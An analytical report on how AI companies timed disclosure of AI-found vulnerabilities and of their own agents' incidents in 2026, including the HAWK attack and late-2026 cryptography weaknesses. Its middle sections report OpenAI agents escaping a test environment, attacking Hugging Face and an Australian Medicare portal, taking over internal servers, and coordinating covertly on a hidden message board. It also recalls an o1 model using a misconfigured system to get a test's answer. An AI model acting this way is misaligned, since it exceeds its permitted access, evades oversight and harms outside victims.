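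Silvanovich and Anthropic also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it, so it shouldn't affect the deadline. But a severe flaw does more damage if attackers find it, so its expected harm is higher even when the chance of discovery is the same. This gives Anthropic some reason to want severe flaws fixed first, though setting shorter deadlines for them also means publishing the most dangerous flaws soonest if the maintainer is late.

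Anthropic hasn't always enforced its disclosure deadline. Soon after it began listing its findings on a public dashboard, the security company VulnCheck noticed that 10 findings past the 90-day deadline were missing from it. By November, Anthropic still hadn't published some serious flaws that were past the deadline, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one. Holding them back may have helped the software's users, but maintainers who saw this happen have less reason to believe Anthropic will enforce the 30-day deadline.

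The policy also leaves plenty of room for delay. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if a maintainer is making progress, and longer ones for unusually complex fixes. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects.

Maintainers may be unable to keep up. At Black Hat that August, Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said that the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities was larger than ever (Miller, 2026, *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*). Anthropic tries to help by including a patch with its reports when it can, and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

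### Claiming credit without revealing the flaw

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of them. Publishing the rest as evidence would have helped attackers, so Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their reports instead.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a mathematical function computes from a document. Anyone with the document can compute the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the document. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that matches the first one's hash. A finder can therefore use one as follows:

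1. Write a full report of the flaw and compute its hash.
2. Publish only the hash, on a date that other people can confirm.
3. Tell the vendor, and wait for the fix or the deadline.
4. Publish the report, so that anyone can compute its hash and check it against the earlier one.

If the two hashes match, the finder had that exact report on the earlier date and keeps the credit for finding the flaw first, even if someone else publishes it in the meantime. This removes one reason to rush publication. Verdult and his co-authors used a hash in much the same way in 2013, when a court stopped them from publishing their paper on car keys.

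A published hash can reveal a short, predictable report, because someone could hash thousands of guesses until one matched. A careful finder therefore adds random characters to the text before hashing it. A hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, so readers have to take that on trust until the report comes out. Anthropic promised to reveal the reports behind its April hashes within 135 days of telling the vendor. For a flaw it reported on the day of the launch, that meant 20 August, over four months after the headlines.

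The description a finder publishes next to a hash can matter more than the hash itself. Carlini and colleagues said that one of their hashes was for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, and that the monitor was written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. They didn't name the product, but few products fit that description, and a person with a good model could have searched them all. Anthropic was more careful with its later dashboard, which shows only the hash and a date until the company has told the maintainer.

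That date is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic takes it from its own records and it can be earlier than the day anyone computed the hash or put it on the page. In a dispute over who was first, an independent copy of the page would be stronger evidence. The dashboard keeps withdrawn entries visible, which helps because a finder who could quietly delete hashes might post many doubtful claims and later reveal only the correct ones. The dashboard had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

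### HAWK, a week before Black Hat

When a weakness is in a cryptographic algorithm, there may be nothing to patch. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message came from a particular sender. Its designers, who included researchers from Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI, meant it to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review.

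On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematical structure. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

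| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic shares the attack with HAWK's designers |
| Before 28 July | US government and industry partners get advance copies |
| 28 July | Anthropic publishes the attack and notifies NIST's public mailing list |
| 29 July | The designers withdraw HAWK |
| 5 August | Talks begin at Black Hat |

The designers had between 28 and 57 days, depending on when in June they heard. Nobody was using HAWK, so the delay put no users at risk, and it gave the designers, who were best able to judge the attack, time to do so. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic thanked them for helping to verify it, without specifying how, and that they confirmed the weakness when they withdrew the scheme. The delay did have a small drawback, because other experts reviewing HAWK for NIST spent those weeks studying a scheme that its designers already knew was in trouble.

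There is no public evidence that Black Hat affected the timing of the announcement, which came eight days before the conference's talks. Anthropic doesn't mention Black Hat in its account, and says it published after a period of consultation with the US government and industry leaders. It also describes a delay in checking the announcement's second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The model found that attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Anthropic may have held back the HAWK result to announce the two together, though it doesn't say so.

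Publishing the week before Black Hat could have helped a company get attention there, because reporters were preparing for the conference and attendees were looking for something to talk about. But waiting eight days would have brought a bigger audience. The date therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic timed its post for the conference. Only its internal schedule or its messages to reporters could show that. The timing mattered little for HAWK because no deployed system was affected. It would matter much more if a model broke cryptography that people rely on, and Anthropic asks in its post how researchers should handle such a finding.

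## When AI companies reveal their own incidents

When an AI company's own system does the damage, often nobody outside the company is able to disclose the incident if the company delays. The company discovers the incident, fixes the problem and writes the announcement, so no independent finder is holding it to a 90-day deadline. By contrast, if Anthropic had kept the HAWK attack secret for too long, the scheme's designers could have published it themselves.

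The company can therefore wait until something else forces it to publish or makes publishing attractive. In 2026, companies sometimes published because of a notice from a victim or a report by outside researchers, and once because of an invitation to speak at Black Hat. Several laws also set reporting deadlines, but these had little effect on when the public found out.

### Six weeks of announcements

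The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents ended on 13 July 2026. The details came out in stages until late August.

| Date in 2026 | Who published | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its models were responsible, and had also moved through part of its own research environment |
| By 28 July | Hugging Face | A 23-page technical account with the dates of the attack |
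| 28 July | OpenAI | The name of the software the agents had exploited to get out, and their use of accounts at four other services |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Plans for an outside review of the agents' behaviour |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at Black Hat | The agents' message board, and an earlier takeover of one of OpenAI's own systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A 37-page report, including warning signs that staff had seen in May and June |
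| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | How many agents had used the message board and joined the attack |

Hugging Face's notice of the breach hastened OpenAI's disclosure. Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent but could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an internal alert started an investigation at OpenAI, which found that its agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI announced that it was responsible the following day.

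OpenAI probably couldn't have kept its involvement secret for long. According to its technical report, Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have linked the incident to OpenAI on their own.

OpenAI's week-long delay in naming the exploited software looks like a short disclosure embargo that ended when it should have. In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) described the flaw only in general terms and said it was working with the vendor on a patch. It named the product, Artifactory, on 28 July. By the next day the vendor, JFrog, had confirmed a fix, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

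### What OpenAI first revealed on stage

The speakers at Black Hat were Eric Wallace, who works on alignment at OpenAI, and Michael Dalton, who works on security. SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026) reports that they revealed the message board, on which agents meant to work separately had been leaving each other notes since May. They also described a separate incident on 4–6 July, in which agents took over OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, a store for software packages. They disclosed that the agents had kept attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July and had eventually gained administrator access to a group of its servers.

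Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* led with the earlier breach, but that story was already partly public. OpenAI had acknowledged on 21 July that the agents moved through its research environment on their way to the internet. The new information was that OpenAI had caught its agents in early July, believed it had fixed the problem and restarted the tests. This gave people much more reason to ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

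According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, Black Hat's organisers had asked OpenAI to speak, and OpenAI published no blog post or written report with the talk. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the presentation "last-minute". The video came out the next day, much sooner than usual for a Black Hat talk.

OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote on X, "Given its complexity, we think it's important to share what happened". In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that it wanted the wider community to learn from the incident. These are good reasons to explain the attack in public, but they don't explain why people had to learn about the message board from a conference talk when OpenAI was already updating a page on its website.

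### Did the talk bring the facts out sooner?

The talk came 21 days before OpenAI's written report. In July, OpenAI had promised a technical report in the coming weeks, and at the time of the talk it was still using AI to search more than 7 billion log entries. Without the invitation to speak, it would probably have waited for that report to disclose the message board. A company with a speaking slot has to decide by a set date what it is ready to say, even if its investigation isn't finished.

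But OpenAI already knew the main facts. On 5 July, 31 days before the talk, its responders found evidence that somebody had taken over Artifactory. On 20 July, 16 days before the talk, they shut down 311 storage areas that the agents had used for the message board. OpenAI mentioned neither the takeover nor the message board in its notice of 21 July or its update of 28 July. In the update, OpenAI wrote that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, although it had already begun rebuilding a group of its own servers that the agents had compromised. It may have meant only activity against other companies. OpenAI had already cut off the agents' access to Artifactory, so it did not need to keep the message board secret while a vendor prepared a patch.

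Black Hat seems to have brought the facts out about three weeks earlier than OpenAI had planned, but at least eight days later than OpenAI could have published them. The conference deserves some credit for the earlier disclosure, though OpenAI could have avoided the eight-day delay by adding a couple of sentences to its July update. The date when the organisers invited OpenAI doesn't appear to be public. If OpenAI had already accepted by 28 July, it would have had a reason to save material for the talk.

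The delay mattered most to other companies that test powerful agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's first announcement. If they found those cases by searching their logs after reading about OpenAI's, an earlier description of the message board would have given them something else to search for. OpenAI may have warned them privately. The delay probably made little difference to anyone else, because the attack was over.

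The facts that reflected worst on OpenAI came out last, in writing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, disclosed that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The technical report adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in the same hacking test on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Neither fact is in Willison's timeline of the talk. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

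The technical report omits the examples of agents' messages that staff had shown on stage at the conference, though OpenAI printed some in its accompanying post (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation or confirm what the company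 had said at Black Hat. The dates on which OpenAI's staff learned each fact therefore come from the company's own account.

### A wiki full of agents' messages

OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering its own role. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, and OpenAI was much slower to disclose its involvement when the victim hadn't done so.

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on about 17,000 posts they had found on DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, dates the episode to May.

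OpenAI responded on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, Gizmodo reports. On 16 September, 12 days after the researchers published, OpenAI released six more cases and a disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). OpenAI also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

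OpenAI may already have been working on these rules, since it promised clearer procedures for handling incidents in its August technical report. But the researchers' report made the rules difficult to postpone. The researchers depended on the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages. If an agent breaks into a private system, it may leave no evidence that outsiders can read.

### The Medicare portal

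In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages presented to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
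| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have heard by this date |
| 24 September | News outlets report the breach after the government reveals it |

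The agency heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, because it discovered the breach only in a later review of billions of agent runs. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have spent some of them checking what the agent had taken, and it told the agency it had found no sign of access to patients' records or personal information. But it could have warned the agency first and sent those findings later.

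OpenAI also reported the incident as if it had merely found a flaw. It emailed the address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. A phone call saying that OpenAI's own agent had broken in would probably have reached senior officials faster. The government was slow too, taking nine days to get the news from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office.

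The messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. In the end, the Australian government revealed it (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*).

OpenAI had a good reason not to announce the breach with its six other cases on 16 September. The agency had confirmed the flaw only the day before, and publicity might have drawn attackers to it. That doesn't justify OpenAI's delay in telling the agency, which had to fix the flaw.

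By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical, but discovered or disclosed them only months later. Publishing cases in batches can add to the delay, because cases that are ready early may have to wait for the others. It also turns several bad news stories into one. Still, outsiders would probably never have heard of many of these cases without OpenAI's reports.

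### Safety reports on launch day

AI companies also reveal a new model's misbehaviour in the safety report, often called a system card, that accompanies its launch. When OpenAI launched its first o1 models on 12 September 2024, the report described a hacking test whose target had failed to start. The model got the answer anyway by using a misconfigured system that wasn't meant to be part of the test. The public learned of this on launch day, regardless of when the test had taken place.

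Publishing a safety report at launch works well for customers, who learn about a model's risks when they can first use it. It works less well for other people, because a postponed launch also delays the report, and a cancelled launch may mean there is no report at all. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody could have expected a launch-day report on it.

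California's frontier AI law, SB 53, follows the same division. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. Large developers submit confidential summaries to the state of their assessments of risks from models they use internally, under the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack.

A company can also publish a safety finding before a launch. By 25 August OpenAI had announced that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had crossed a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The early announcement gave other organisations some time to prepare and also let OpenAI tell customers that a very capable model was coming.

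### What the law requires

Most legal deadlines for AI incidents concern reports to officials, who don't have to publish them.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California's SB 53 | Discovering that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
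| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Learning of an exploited vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for a warning and 72 for a fuller notice | Cybersecurity authorities, and affected users |

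The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring public notice, because makers must inform affected users as well as the authorities. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines apply only to reports to the authorities.

California exempts AI companies' incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the governor and legislature an annual report, with the incidents anonymised and combined. This confidentiality protects companies that report a weakness before they have fixed it, but it also makes compliance with the reporting law hard to check. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local.

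California's 15-day deadline didn't apply to the Hugging Face attack at all. At the same hearing, a state official said it "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that actually occurs
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
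- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The agents hurt nobody, and the state evidently didn't think the last category applied. New York's shorter deadline won't help if a similar attack also falls below New York's threshold.

The EU's AI Act may not cover this case, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice under the Act agree to make an initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices matched the Californian law and the EU code. Its agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory two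 days earlier, but OpenAI didn't disclose this until August.

The Cyber Resilience Act would require JFrog, which makes Artifactory, to report the flaws in it, not OpenAI. The Act's reporting rules weren't yet in force in July, and even now it isn't clear how they would apply. The Act defines an exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used. An AI agent trying to pass a test may not count as a malicious actor, although the flaw it found would be just as useful to a criminal.

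Some of the companies and lawmakers involved want stronger rules. OpenAI has asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena argue that the incident shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

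Lowering California's threshold would not have helped Services Australia much. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had until 27 August to report it, 15 days after its security team had it on record. The report would have gone to Californian officials, who may pass such reports to other state agencies or the federal government. The law doesn't mention foreign governments or the victims of an incident.

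A duty to tell victims would address that delay more directly. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within 72 hours of discovering the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery, because a deadline that starts only then gives a company no reason to search its logs sooner.

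## The encryption weaknesses of late 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide how to disclose weaknesses in cryptography while rumours of something worse were spreading. A duty to tell victims within 72 hours would be of little use for a flaw in the encryption that protects most of the internet, because nearly everyone is a potential victim and a warning to all of them would also reach attackers.

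The rumours mixed up two sets of findings. Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a type designed to resist quantum computers, and published it in full. Anthropic and OpenAI had also separately found weaknesses in cryptography that people use today. By 6 December they had not released a method or named an affected algorithm.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Findings concerned |
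|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Anthropic sends drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government | Lattice papers |
| Mid-November | Rumours start that an AI company has broken widely used encryption | Unclear |
| 25 and 27 November | Computer scientist Scott Aaronson blogs that AI companies hold unpublished results | Probably both |
| 28 November | The Guardian reports the rumours | Unclear |
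| 28–29 November | People notice a new review group's website, which lists a forthcoming statement | Lattice papers |
| 30 November | A German agency says it is examining claims about RSA encryption | None confirmed |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, and the review group its assessment | Lattice papers |
| 2 December | US agencies warn of discoveries that affect cryptography in use | Weaknesses in current cryptography |
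| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that the discoveries are theirs | Weaknesses in current cryptography |

### An attack too slow to use

Much of the internet relies on RSA, a method of encryption and signing that is secure only while nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. A big enough quantum computer could do that, so NIST has been publishing replacement standards since 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. To break either standard, an attacker has to solve problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Both standards use lattices with extra structure, which keeps the keys small but might give an attacker something to exploit.

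One of Anthropic's four papers describes a quantum attack whose running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, n, but much more slowly than an exponential. To illustrate with simplified, invented formulas, suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes n^(log₂ n). At n = 256, both take 2⁶⁴ steps. At n = 512, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one only 2⁸¹, so doubling n protects users much less than they had thought.

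The real attack is far slower than that. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, reviewed the papers before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Previously known attacks need vastly less computation and are still impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components and keeping n at 256, whereas the new attack gains its advantage as n grows.

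CIRG expects the attack to improve, but it recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards. A quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources, so waiting would leave people less secure. The group also suggested combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and building systems that let their owners replace a scheme quickly. Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, was more pessimistic about structured lattices. He recalled asking in 2022 why NIST didn't simply accept larger keys in return for less structure, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him.

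Publishing the whole method therefore put nobody's data at immediate risk. The 14 days between the drafts and the papers gave the reviewers time to prepare an explanation of this for the day of publication. Without that explanation, some organisations might have taken an attack on the new standards as a reason to stay with RSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) points out that NIST had already chosen HQC, a backup standard built on different mathematics. But involving reviewers also meant more people knew a result was coming.

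### Two weeks of rumour

According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), rumours had built for two weeks before the papers appeared, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. The rumours therefore started around the day Anthropic sent out its drafts. A leak from someone who had seen the drafts would explain the timing, but so might a leak about the other weaknesses. People were also ready to believe such rumours because AI companies had just published proofs of several famous open problems.

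On 25 November Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a post mostly about those proofs, wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies were withholding one or more "bombshells" in code-breaking. He was much less confident about what the bombshells were, and he worried that people had garbled the details in retelling them. Two days later Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, wrote that he had specific information that a major theoretical result would come out soon and would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had also heard many rumours of dangerous breaks but had nothing specific to support them.

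That distinction held up well, but it was harder to preserve in a headline. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, described the Guardian's story of 28 November as an account of rumours and noted that the newspaper had found no company announcement to confirm them. A day later, in his article on the lattice papers, Otto wrote that the Guardian had reported the labs were withholding significant findings. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase felt it had to respond that weekend, and told customers it knew of no specific, actionable information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

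CIRG's website added to the speculation. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to it on X. The site said the group advises on "how to disclose a break" and listed a forthcoming statement with no text. CIRG had not yet published anything. Weis then wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. Anthropic didn't answer CyberScoop's questions about the group or the rumours. People had only a blank statement and the names of 21 well-known cryptographers to go on, whereas Dan Kaminsky could point people to a patch when he asked them not to speculate about his DNS flaw in 2008.

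Then the title of the main paper leaked. Charles Hoskinson, whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that another user, Michael DeBono, worked out the title by having two AI models guess plausible wordings until one matched the hash. The leak reassured experts because the title referred to quantum algorithms and lattices, not to RSA.

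The rumour had reached government by the morning of 30 November, when Germany's Federal Office for Information Security announced that it was "intensively reviewing claims" about a break of RSA-2048, the common version of RSA with 2,048-bit keys. The agency hadn't reported finding a break, but the Reuters story about its review appears in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) under a headline warning that RSA might have been cracked. People who read only the headline could have mistaken the agency's review for evidence that the rumour was true.

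Anthropic published the papers late that day. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Cryptography Bombshell Revealed to Be ‘Nothingburger’ in a Good Way*, contrasted them with the weekend's talk of apocalypse. Aaronson asked why, if there was no imminent threat, Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours started. Waiting for the reviewers was a reasonable justification for the first several days, but a weaker one once people were asking whether their bank was safe. Anthropic could have released a short statement that the coming result did not affect systems in use, and published the mathematics later.

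Such a statement would have raised another problem, because Anthropic almost certainly knew about the other weaknesses by then. It described the lattice results as having no "practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems". That was true, but many readers naturally concluded that the rumours had been about the lattice papers. The careful release of the lattice results therefore gave people false comfort about the other weaknesses for two days.

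### Two warnings on one day

On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cyber policy, announced in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies found no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In a separate notice the same day, the NSA urged the people who run or supply the government's secret and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography. The notice described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes that phrase, but neither the notice nor the joint statement supports the article's headline.

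The two statements are compatible. The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread, so there could still be a significant threat to a few targets now, or to many in a few years. The NSA was also writing for people whose information may have to stay secret for decades, and it warned them that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. It mentioned the threat from quantum computers in the same passage, so the strong wording may not have been about the AI discoveries alone.

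Still, someone who saw only one of the statements could have thought that the internet was in danger, or that little had happened. The NSA named no companies or algorithms, and Sabin (2026) noted in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency didn't say whether it meant anything beyond what was already public. Matishak and Martin spotted two clues that it did. The NSA referred to companies in the plural, and it left its advice on lattice-based standards unchanged.

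Eight large companies backed the government's call the same day. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Cloudflare's chief executive also wrote publicly that the matter was a big deal and hinted that some things were worse than a break of RSA-2048. These remarks were probably the least helpful kind of disclosure, because they alarmed people without telling them anything they could use.

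On 3 December, the Financial Times reported the companies' role. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, told the newspaper that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not the ones in Anthropic's papers. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

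The companies confirmed this on Saturday 5 December in a joint statement with OpenAI that Anthropic (2026) published. Their researchers had found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

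The Axios story *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described the companies and officials as coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings that had "rattled markets". Most of the calming facts would have been just as safe to publish on 2 December. An attacker gains little from learning that the new standards are unaffected, or that the discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers. If the agencies had included both facts in their first statement, people would have spent three fewer days guessing.

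### What a warning without a method can do

The companies and the government used partial disclosure, revealing that a weakness exists while withholding how to exploit it. Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had argued for this in a Nature article on the rumours, which Tangermann quotes. Yu thought that if a company had a practical attack, it should say so publicly without giving the details and allow people a grace period to move to something safe.

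The argument is stronger for cryptography than for ordinary software, because replacing an algorithm takes far longer than patching a program, and some of the equipment that uses it may stay in service for decades. A warning can speed up the replacement without showing anyone how to carry out an attack. The US government had already ordered its agencies to start replacing their encryption. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a June memorandum from the White House budget office, put into effect an executive order that President Trump had signed two days earlier. Under the order, agencies must move their most important systems to the new encryption keys by 2030 and the new signatures by 2031, and complete the whole migration by 2035.

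Publicity about a weakness can also protect people before an attack becomes practical. If an eavesdropper records encrypted messages in December 2026 and learns how to read them in 2029, upgrading the encryption in 2028 won't protect those messages. Upgrading in 2027 would protect everything sent between then and 2029. A forger, by contrast, needs a working attack when forging the signature, which may be why the order gives agencies an extra year for signatures.

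System owners also knew what to switch to, because new standards already existed and the companies said those standards didn't share the weaknesses. By contrast, people who followed the EFAIL warning in 2018 had to turn off a feature that had no comparable replacement. Ordinary users can't change a website's encryption themselves and depend on the site, the browser and the phone maker to do it.

Withholding the method probably won't keep it secret until the migration is finished. Even at RAND's old rediscovery rate for software flaws, there is a 21 percent chance that someone else finds a given weakness within four years. At a rate of 20 percent a year, the chance is 59 percent. These rates may not apply well to mathematics. But two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, and they acknowledged that labs outside the United States are doing research too. They didn't say whether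 they had found the same weakness. If both found the same one, that would strongly suggest a third team could find it soon.

The drawbacks mostly affect the people who have to act on the warning. A bank with a thousand systems can't replace the encryption in all of them at once, and without the name of an algorithm it can't tell which to replace first. The NSA's guidance helps only indirectly. The agency tells operators to remove several methods that the government hasn't approved, including some common on websites, in software signing and in cryptocurrencies. It doesn't say that anyone has broken them, and they would have been on such a list anyway. Where an upgrade isn't yet possible, it allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

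Attackers looking for the weakness can read the same guidance. The NSA presumably wouldn't recommend a stopgap it knew was badly broken, and the companies have ruled out NIST's post-quantum standards. Each assurance narrows the search a little. An attacker with a capable model and enough money could try every remaining candidate, so withholding the algorithm's name may hinder the bank more than the attacker. But naming it would tell attackers who can afford only one search where to look. Outsiders can't say which effect is larger without knowing how hard the weakness is to find.

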